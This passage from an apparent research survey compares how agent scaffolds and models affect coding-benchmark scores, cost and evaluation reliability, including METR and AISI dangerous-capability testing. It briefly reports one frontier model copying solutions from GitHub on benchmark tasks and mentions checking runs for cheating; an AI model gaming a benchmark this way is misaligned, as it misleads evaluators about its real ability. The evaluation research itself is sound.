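A scaffold limits what an agent can do, but it largely determines what the agent does only when those limits are narrow. A fixed pipeline determines most of what happens in a run, while a bare ReAct loop with a shell determines very little.

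### Large gains in a small context window

The clearest gains from changing only the scaffold come from runs that are short of context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a scaffold called Yuj on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the plain configuration, the model read the whole conversation at every step, and the run ended when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. The other configuration, which Lewis calls a closed loop, made three changes:

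- Once the prompt filled half the window, it cut the middle out of older tool results. The newest four stayed whole.
- It watched for repeated failures and for long stretches of reading without an edit, and told the model to try something else.
- It corrected or blocked a few predictable command mistakes.

With a window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 43 tasks in the plain configuration and 72 in the closed loop. At the same window size, the closed loop raised Devstral's total from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8's from 32 to 54 and Nemotron's from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. With a window of 262,144 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 102 tasks in the plain configuration and 101 in the closed loop.

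A 20,480-token window is tiny by current standards, and the run in the earlier cost example would fill it in about 20 steps. Part of the gain also comes from letting runs continue, since the closed loop took about twice as many model turns as the plain configuration (6,517 versus 3,280).

Lewis didn't test the three changes separately, but the shortening probably produced most of the gain. An agent can repeat itself in a large window too, so if the warnings about stalled work had produced most of the gain, some of it should have remained there. The result is strong evidence about context handling but weak evidence about the loop, which was ReAct in both configurations.

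### Models and scaffolds that fit badly

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports large differences between scaffolds. The team, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran four models in four scaffolds on up to six benchmarks, with four runs per task. They collected 52,168 trajectories, including some from extra conditions. One scaffold, DeepAgents, is a general-purpose agent from the company LangChain. The table gives average percentage pass rates on 45 SWE-bench tasks.

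| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

MiniMax solved twice as many tasks in OpenCode as in Codex CLI, while DeepSeek solved slightly more in Codex CLI. The scaffold also changed which model did better. MiniMax beat DeepSeek by about 31 points in OpenCode but lost to it by about 6 in Codex CLI.

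Zhang and colleagues also measured valid completion, the share of runs that end normally and leave something the grader can evaluate, whether or not the result is correct. DeepSeek's rate, averaged over four benchmarks, was between 91.3% and 94.0% in all four scaffolds. For this model at least, the scaffold had little effect on how reliably a run finished.

A run can also end validly without the agent having done the task well. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, every Kimi run in Codex CLI ended validly, but the average score was 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, only 53% of Kimi's runs ended validly, but the average score was 59.

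In 40.5% of the Kimi runs in Pi, the model's reasoning included a next action, but the reply contained neither a tool call nor visible text. Pi ends a run when the model makes no tool call, so the agent stopped mid-task. OpenCode has the same stop rule, but the researchers found no such replies in its runs. Something else in the scaffold, perhaps the prompt or the tool format, must have affected how often Kimi produced them. These replies explain little of the low score because the affected Pi runs scored almost as well as the others.

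Sometimes a scaffold doesn't work properly with a model. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) has agents write tests for code that has changed. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both succeeded on 77.5% of the tasks. In SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 66.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 68.6%. Scaffold failures ended 14.1% of the Claude runs and 10.1% of the Gemini runs in SWE-agent, enough to account for both gaps. A better adapter might close the gaps without changing the loop.

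### Comparing a scaffold change with a rerun

Agents vary from run to run, so a difference in results between two scaffolds may be due to chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) accounted for this by rerunning agents with nothing changed and checking whether a new scaffold changed the results more than a rerun did.

They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All seven attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, about 445 of which could be graded. The table gives the percentage of hard tasks solved, averaged over reruns where there were any. One task equals about 2.2 percentage points.

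| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.3 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9 | 48.9 | 42.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2 | 55.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.2 | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 |

Each scaffold did best with two of the models, and Claude Code tied with mini-SWE-agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liu and Han also counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs. The median was 13% of the hard tasks for a rerun, 13% for a change of scaffold, and 26% for a change of model.

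Liu and Han then compared which files the agents edited, using a similarity score that is 1 when two runs edit exactly the same files. The score was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after a scaffold swap and 0.74 after a model swap. The model edited mostly the same files whether it had Claude Code's specialised tools or only a shell.

If a scaffold made certain tasks solvable, it should keep solving them in repeat runs. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, only one of two scaffolds solved the task in each of the two rounds of runs. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

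On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that scaffolds matter greatly, because these two scaffolds are so different. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, has separate tools for files, and compacts long conversations. mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens, has one tool, and never compacts conversations.

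Changing Claude Code made little difference either. Liu and Han tested it without its editing tools, without its shell, and in a release from a year earlier. With Claude Opus 5, the number of hard tasks each version solved was within one of the normal product's total.

The two large exceptions both involved OpenCode, which solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the easier tasks than the other scaffolds when using Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 of these runs, the model's reply hit the output length limit and OpenCode let the run end there; 33 of them failed. Claude Code asks the model to continue in this situation, and this small rule in its control loop probably explains part of the gap. When Liu and Han raised the output limit on 73 affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 in 146 runs, though that could be chance (p = 0.076).

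OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, and it led in both rounds. On the easier tasks, the two agents differed by less than two points. A developer who tested only one of these models, or only one set of tasks, would misjudge OpenCode.

These results don't really contradict those of Zhang and colleagues. The lowest scores in their table come from Codex CLI and DeepAgents, which Liu and Han didn't test. OpenAI builds Codex CLI for its own models, so it may work poorly with MiniMax and Kimi.

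*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared DeepAgents with the model makers' own scaffolds on 80 tasks, most of them from private repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in DeepAgents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in DeepAgents (95% interval for the difference −4.4 to +6.9). These intervals allow differences of several points in either direction, so neither result shows that the scaffolds are equally good. But DeepAgents clearly did much better relative to the other scaffolds with these two models than it had with Kimi or MiniMax.

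The Opus average also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. If the pattern is real, a near-zero difference on a mixed benchmark may not mean that the scaffold has no effect.

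### Most of these studies compare one ReAct loop with another

All the scaffolds compared so far run some form of ReAct. Replacing Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent changes the tools, prompts and context handling, but the model still picks an action, reads the result and picks the next. The 0.2-point difference between them is therefore almost no evidence of whether a ReAct loop is better than a fixed pipeline or a tree search.

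Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) included other kinds of loop in *Pairing Matters*. They ran three fairly small models in six scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, once each. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Scaffold | Loop | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | ReAct | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| OpenHands | ReAct | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| mini-SWE-agent | ReAct | 57 | 49 | 22 |
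| SWE-agent | ReAct | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover | Fixed phases | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Agentless | Fixed pipeline | 39 | 23 | 17 |

The four ReAct scaffolds solved about 46 tasks on average, compared with 25 for AutoCodeRover and 26 for Agentless. For every model, the best ReAct scaffold was at least 23 points ahead of both.

The comparison was unfair to the two older designs, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, so it is weaker evidence that the type of loop matters than it looks. Agentless normally writes many patches and uses tests to choose among them, but Zhao and colleagues had it write only one and left out the tests. They also left out AutoCodeRover's regression tests. In the original Agentless experiments, tests clearly improved the choice of patch, so the full version would probably have done better in this comparison.

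Results also varied widely among the ReAct scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in OpenHands but only 22 in SWE-agent, although both use the same type of loop. It did better even in the cut-down Agentless than in SWE-agent. Loop type can't explain the gap between OpenHands and SWE-agent, but execution limits, which differed between scaffolds, may explain part of it.

The planning experiments by Oota and colleagues give cleaner evidence because they changed mainly the control structure and kept the model and tasks the same. On SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of their planning set-ups, including plain ReAct, were 8 points apart for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 15 for Qwen3.6-35B and 16 for Gemma-4-26B. Some of these gaps came from extra computation. With plain ReAct, the best and worst of the three models were 26 points apart. Fan and colleagues tested a smaller change, a to-do list, which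 significantly affected the pass rate of only the smallest of four models.

The control structure can matter, especially for weaker models, but the little direct evidence doesn't show that it matters more than the model. Moatless Tools would allow a better test because it can run the same agent step in a plain loop or a tree search.

### Cost and length

Scaffolds affect cost more than pass rates, though this too depends on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

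Liu and Han traced the differences to the preamble, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, and the number of steps. The number of steps can outweigh the other two. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code averaged 104, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having by far the shortest preamble. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, which found that token use nearly doubled with no significant gain in score.

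*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger figure from running two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 28,142 | 18 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 36,950 | 25 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 841,201 | 26 |
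| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 843,286 | 24 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 1,147,740 | 22 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27 |

With either model, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points. Changing the model in the same scaffold changed token use by at most a factor of about 1.3.

The factor of 40 is hard to believe. With Qwen, Goose's total comes to about 13,000 tokens per task, or a little over 700 per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent, with its very short preamble, sent almost 1,400 tokens in the first call of a run in Liu and Han's experiment. A scaffold that resends the conversation at every turn can't average half of that, so Goose's count probably leaves out most of the repeated input. Vats and Golev took the Goose figure from a different kind of record than the figures for OpenHands and OpenCode,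 and they list token accounting among the possible causes of the gap. OpenHands and OpenCode, which were counted the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

The first version of Arjmandi's study counted cached tokens twice for DeepAgents and greatly overstated its cost. In the corrected figures, DeepAgents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. Some Opus runs left no usage record, so the ratio of the actual bills for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

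Zhao and colleagues sent every model call through one program that counted the tokens. Leaving out Agentless, which makes only about four calls per task, they found that the choice of scaffold changed the tokens per solved task by a factor of 9 to 18 for the same model. The highest figure was 87.8 million tokens per solved task, for Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent. These figures include tokens from failed runs, so they are especially high when a model and scaffold rarely succeed together.

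The number of steps an agent takes, however, seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the scaffold. Among the same five scaffolds, changing the scaffold changed the median number of model calls by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4, while changing the model within one scaffold changed it by a factor of 2.1 to 6.8. In SWE-agent, for example, Devstral Small made 25 calls in a typical run and Qwen3-Coder-Next made 169.

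Scaffolds can also solve the same tasks but stop at different times. With Opus 4.8, 32 of 160 DeepAgents runs hit Arjmandi's 20-minute limit, compared with one run in Anthropic's scaffold. In 11 of those 32 runs, the correct patch was already in place when time ran out.

### Kinds of failure

Vats and Golev report that each scaffold fails in its own way, regardless of the model. Goose tends to give up when stuck, OpenHands tends to submit a plausible but wrong solution or run out of turns, and OpenCode tends to run out of time. If this held generally, it would be good evidence that scaffolds determine behaviour.

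The counts fit this description only in part. OpenHands stands out, with 14 wrong submissions across the two models, while the other scaffolds had none. But OpenCode's most common failure, in 31 of its 53 failed runs, was the same as Goose's. The experiment also limited Goose and OpenHands to 40 turns but set no turn limit for OpenCode, so OpenCode couldn't run out of turns and had more opportunity to run out of time.

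Zhao and colleagues found no such stable patterns in 1,100 failed runs. In SWE-agent, 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs got stuck or used up their budget, compared with 35% for GLM-4.7-Flash and 25% for Devstral Small. In OpenHands, the share for Qwen3-Coder-Next was 32%. Claude models labelled the runs, and two of them agreed on 71% of the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between 95% and 25% is too large for labelling errors to explain.

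A new scaffold therefore changes pass rates greatly only when context is short or the model and scaffold are poorly matched, and it changes cost greatly only with some models. Pass rates don't change greatly when a strong model moves between well-made ReAct scaffolds.

### Do better models depend less on the scaffold?

Benchmark scores suggest that the scaffold around a model might affect how well an agent performs. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model in different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its maker's scaffold, a gap of 10.9 points. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% and 76.2% respectively, a gap of 2.0 points.

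Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, because a model that already solves most tasks has less room to improve. The share of failures that the maker's scaffold removed doesn't shrink as steadily. It was 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8% for Gemini 3 Pro. On Liu and Han's easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code, which is 29% fewer failures, although the difference isn't significant. Claude Code had no advantage on the hard tasks, where there was more room to improve. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

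Companies now train models to work as agents, which is one reason to expect the scaffold to matter less over time. A 2023 model needed code to make it run the tests and read the log, but a current model may do this by itself because it has been trained on thousands of similar tasks. Training may therefore have moved the test-and-repair loop from the scaffold into the model. That would explain the near tie between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but so would larger context windows and better general ability.

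Training can also tie a model to a particular scaffold, so a loop it learned with one set of tools may not carry over to another. Mistral developed Devstral Small with the company behind OpenHands, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment the model solved 54 tasks in OpenHands but only 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han cite another study in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's trajectories lost up to 29 points in a different scaffold, while models without this training varied far less.

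Developers also adapt scaffolds to models. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode gives GPT models a patch format for edits and other models a tool that replaces text. OpenAI sends each Codex model its own prompt and tool settings from a server, so it can retune the scaffold on the day it releases a model. A scaffold may therefore be a slightly different program when it runs a different model.

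None of these studies includes a direct test, which would run the same model from before and after agent training in both a bare ReAct loop and a scaffold that enforces testing. If training has taught the model to follow the loop on its own, enforced testing should help the earlier version much more than the later one.

### Which matters more?

Scores on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, varied more with the model than with the scaffold, which is evidence against the remaining premise that changing the model matters less. Liu and Han cite results from the benchmark in which five scaffolds with the same model scored within 4.9 points of one another, while twelve models in the same scaffold spanned 16.8 points.

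These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a larger group usually has a wider spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 2.33 standard deviations for five scores and about 3.26 for twelve. Dividing by these factors gives standard deviations of 2.1 points for scaffolds and 5.2 for models, which lowers the ratio from 3.4 to about 2.5.

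The table applies the same correction to three of the experiments above, using the average spread in each direction. All figures are percentage points.

| Experiment | Scaffolds, models | Spread across scaffolds | Spread across models | Standard deviation, scaffolds | Standard deviation, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 5, 12 | 4.9 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 3, 7 | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.5 | 20.8 |
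| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench tasks | 4, 4 | 21.8 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6, 3 | 36.3 | 22.2 | 14.3 | 13.1 |

The estimates are crude because each rests on a handful of scaffolds and models and includes the ordinary variation between runs, but they show why researchers disagree. Liu and Han's models range from Qwen3.6-35B, which solved about a quarter of the hard tasks, to Claude Opus 5.5, which solved about four fifths. No scaffold could plausibly make up that difference. Zhao and colleagues' three models were much closer in ability, averaging between 32.5 and 43.5 tasks out of 100, and scaffold and model had about equal effects.

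The model mattered more than the scaffold in three of the four experiments, and the scaffold's small lead in the fourth is well within the error of the estimate. The scaffold therefore does not matter more as a general rule. Someone choosing between two models of similar ability should still test both in the scaffold they intend to use, because a bad pairing can reduce performance by more than the difference between the models.

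The claim about loops therefore has little support. A scaffold limits what an agent can do, and it can hold back a good model by cutting off its replies or filling its context. Within those limits, the model has more influence than the scaffold on which tasks the agent solves, and both affect the cost of a run. Few experiments have tested whether a different type of loop would change this, because nearly all have compared one ReAct loop with another.

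## Measuring agents when the loop is part of what is measured

An agent's benchmark score depends on its model, its scaffold, its budget and the number of attempts it gets, but most leaderboards report only one figure. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that when a new entry scores higher, readers can't tell whether the model improved, the scaffold improved or the two just work well together. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task when given the best scaffold for that task. This probably overstates how much the scaffolds differ, because choosing the best scaffold for each task also selects lucky runs.

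### Connecting the agent to the benchmark

To be tested on coding tasks, an agent built for other work needs an adapter, which is code that gives it the task and collects its patch. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much the adapter can affect the score. They ran OpenClaw, a messaging assistant, with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 tasks in eight groups of programming languages. It solved 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs.

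With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its patch as text, where one wrong line number can make the patch unusable. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches. The full adapter lets the model edit files and then exports the changes itself, which cut the share of patches that couldn't be applied to under 1.5%. Among the patches that applied, about 62% solved the task with the minimal adapter and 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap between the adapters therefore came from the patch format.

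Graders can also fail correct work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On one task, the old grader couldn't apply its hidden tests if the agent had edited the same test data file. Faults like this caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to be marked as failed.

Other faults raise scores. Some task containers in Claw-SWE-Bench still held later versions of the code, including the official fix. After Zheng and colleagues removed them, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.0 points lower in OpenClaw. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. The team now blocks all network access except to the model and grades each patch in a fresh container.

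### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most probable token, scores varied, partly because of rounding and the way servers group requests.

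Small differences early in a run can determine whether an agent solves a task. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In the first run, the agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a rule of thumb for how many runs a comparison needs. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, detecting a true difference d takes about

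n = 16s²/d²

runs of each agent, for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. The median standard deviation in Bjarnason's experiment was 1.5 points. A two-point difference therefore needs 16 × 2.25/4 = 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point difference needs 36. Liu and Han mention a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code that Zhipu AI advertises for its own scaffold, which would take six or seven runs of each to confirm.

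Chance matters even more on a single task than on a benchmark, which averages over hundreds of tasks. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairing averages. With three runs of each agent on the same model, the weaker agent would score better 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling two agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

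### A paired comparison by hand

When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the discordant tasks, which one agent solves and the other fails, provide evidence of which agent is better. Dan and colleagues ran the open-weight model Inkling on 642 tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and Pi. The model solved 64 tasks only in mini-SWE-agent and 27 only in Pi, so its solve rate was (64 − 27)/642 ≈ 5.8 percentage points higher in mini-SWE-agent.

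If the scaffolds were equally good, each of the 91 discordant tasks would be like a coin toss, and each scaffold would be expected to win 45.5 of them, with a standard deviation of √91/2 ≈ 4.8. A count of 64 is almost four standard deviations above that, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 comparisons. So mini-SWE-agent is very probably a better scaffold than Pi for Inkling.

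Kimi K3 solved 20 tasks only in mini-SWE-agent and 10 only in Pi. That split is also uneven, but 30 coin tosses come out at least as uneven about 10% of the time. Between Pi and OpenCode, Kimi solved 6 tasks only in Pi and 17 only in OpenCode, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. However, Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck alone is roughly one in four.

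Now suppose the Inkling comparison had used only 45 tasks. With the same 14% rate of disagreement, about six tasks would be discordant.

| Split of six discordant tasks | Difference on 45 tasks | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 4.4 points | 69% |
| 5 to 1 | 8.9 points | 22% |
| 6 to 0 | 13.3 points | 3% |

The most likely split is about 4 to 2, but only 6 to 0 would be significant. Even if the true gap were 13 points and one scaffold won every task on which the two differed, nearly half of all 45-task samples would contain fewer than six such tasks, too few for significance. Liu and Han therefore put the chance of detecting a 13-point gap with 45 tasks at only about half. With 445 tasks, they could detect a gap of about five points four times in five.

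Reruns are still necessary with a paired test. With one model, Liu and Han saw gaps of at most 0.2 points between scaffolds in one run and a significant gap of 3.4 points in the next. Something that affects a whole run, such as a change at the model's provider, can shift results on many tasks in the same direction.

### Attempts that a score can hide

*SWE-agent* (2024) reports that SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved an average of 17.9% of SWE-bench Lite problems per run over six runs, and 32.7% in at least one of the six. Agentless chooses one patch from forty for each problem, so its score also measures something different from the score for a single attempt.

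The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model run in the scaffold it was trained with, solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. A developer who wants an agent to fix code unsupervised probably cares most about the 15.5% figure.

Some evaluations allow extra attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows up to 999 submissions per run, and the model may try a different approach each time. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting score isn't comparable with one from a single submission. In their comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues gave a second attempt to runs that hit the time limit without passing. They applied the rule to every scaffold, but slower combinations still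 got more second attempts.

Developers can also make attempts on the test tasks before the final test. Meta-Harness, a method that automatically rewrites scaffolds, raised the pass rate of the agent GenericAgent by 2.8 to 6.6 points on Claw-SWE-Bench. Meta-Harness had received feedback from the same tasks during development, so Zheng and colleagues caution against treating the gain as a fair comparison with other scaffolds.

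### Limits on time, steps and output

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit. Dan and colleagues graded whatever patch each run had produced by then, and 65 of the 78 passed. If they had counted every timeout as a failure, Gemini's score would have been about 85% instead of 94.9%.

Equal limits can still favour one scaffold. A token limit disadvantages scaffolds with long preambles, a time limit disadvantages models served by slow providers, and a step limit favours agents that do more in each step. Evaluators must also check for smaller limits inside the scaffold, such as the output cap that ended 34 OpenCode runs in Liu and Han's experiment.

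### Models trained in one scaffold

Most public training data for open coding agents comes from runs in OpenHands. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested how well models trained on such data work outside OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that two of these models solved, with the base model's result before each arrow and the trained model's result after it.

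| Trained model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 25.2 → 49.7 | 26.8 → 46.0 | 27.6 → 35.8 | 14.0 → 20.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 29.0 → 52.6 | 23.2 → 44.2 | 18.4 → 8.4 | 8.0 → 37.6 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Its base model also lost 11 points, so the training doesn't explain the whole drop. But the training added 24.5 points in OpenHands and only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Both trained models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, so differences in set-up may have contributed too.

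SWE-Lego did worse than its base model in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read SWE-Lego's tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues think models mainly struggle with the planning habits of an unfamiliar scaffold. SWE-Lego doesn't fit that explanation well, because it gained more from training in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands.

The training method also affects how well a model works in an unfamiliar scaffold. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 30B model fine-tuned on example runs produced valid submissions 17.7% of the time in one such scaffold, while a version trained in synthetic practice environments did so 83.9% of the time.

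### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A low score has more serious consequences when the test is meant to show whether a model could, say, carry out a cyberattack, because a weak scaffold or a small budget could make a dangerous model look safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore wants such tests to measure models at the upper limit of their abilities (*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*). METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommended using the best available scaffold and tools. Even then, a failure shows only that the model failed with that scaffold and budget, and someone may later find a better combination.

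Token budgets have a large effect on results in AISI's cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, called their time horizon. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the higher budget.

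More tokens don't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can see whether an attack worked may need only one success. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success, as in the earlier pass@k example. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so these figures don't give the odds of a real attack succeeding.

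### How METR and AISI choose scaffolds and budgets

METR first tries a model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical problems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Choosing the scaffold on separate tasks avoids the problem with Meta-Harness. Staff also check for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

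METR has also tested whether its own scaffolds limit models' performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code with a simple ReAct scaffold, both running Claude Opus 4.5. When METR repeatedly resampled the data at random and recalculated the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold, which uses one-step lookahead, in only 14.5%.

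Neither difference was significant, and METR says its connections to the commercial scaffolds were still rough. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Increasing Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimate. This differs from AISI's results, perhaps because the tasks were different or because 8 million tokens was already enough for most of them.

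AISI uses different settings for different purposes. To track progress over time, it keeps a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges understates what models can do. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra compute no longer enables models to complete harder tasks.

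Less detail is available about the companies that build the models. AISI writes that leading providers now support better evaluation and reporting, but doesn't name them or give their settings. In March 2026, AISI wrote that the publication of token, turn, cost and time limits was inconsistent across organisations.

### Controls and their costs

| Source of error | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
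| Adapter or grader | Check that the official patch passes and an empty one fails, count unusable patches, and grade in a fresh container | Engineering time |
| Chance | Rerun each agent and compare results task by task | Another full run each time |
| Fit between model and scaffold | Test each model in a common scaffold and in its maker's own | About twice as many runs |
| Limits | Match the budgets and show how the score changes with them | A set of long runs |
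| Hidden attempts | Report single and multiple attempts separately | Little beyond the reruns |
| Unknown settings | Publish versions, prompts, limits and trajectories | Storage and checks for private data |

Reruns are usually the largest expense. Dan and colleagues' Claude Code runs cost an average of $2.90 per task, or about $1,900 for all 642 tasks. Running two such agents nine times each would cost about $33,500. AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $10,000.

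A smaller benchmark saves money but can miss real differences. Zheng and colleagues chose 80 of their 350 tasks for a version that costs about a quarter as much. Its scores stayed within 1.7 points of the full benchmark's on six combinations of model and scaffold that they hadn't used to choose the tasks. This is good enough for catching a broken adapter. But if two agents disagreed on 14% of the 80 tasks, or about 11 tasks, one agent would have to win at least ten of those for a significant result, which is a gap of 11 points.

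One set of long runs is enough to estimate how scores change with the token budget, without rerunning the agent at each limit. METR took finished runs and calculated the score at each smaller token limit by counting any run that was still going at that point as a failure. The estimate is approximate, because an agent that knows it has few tokens left may submit sooner.

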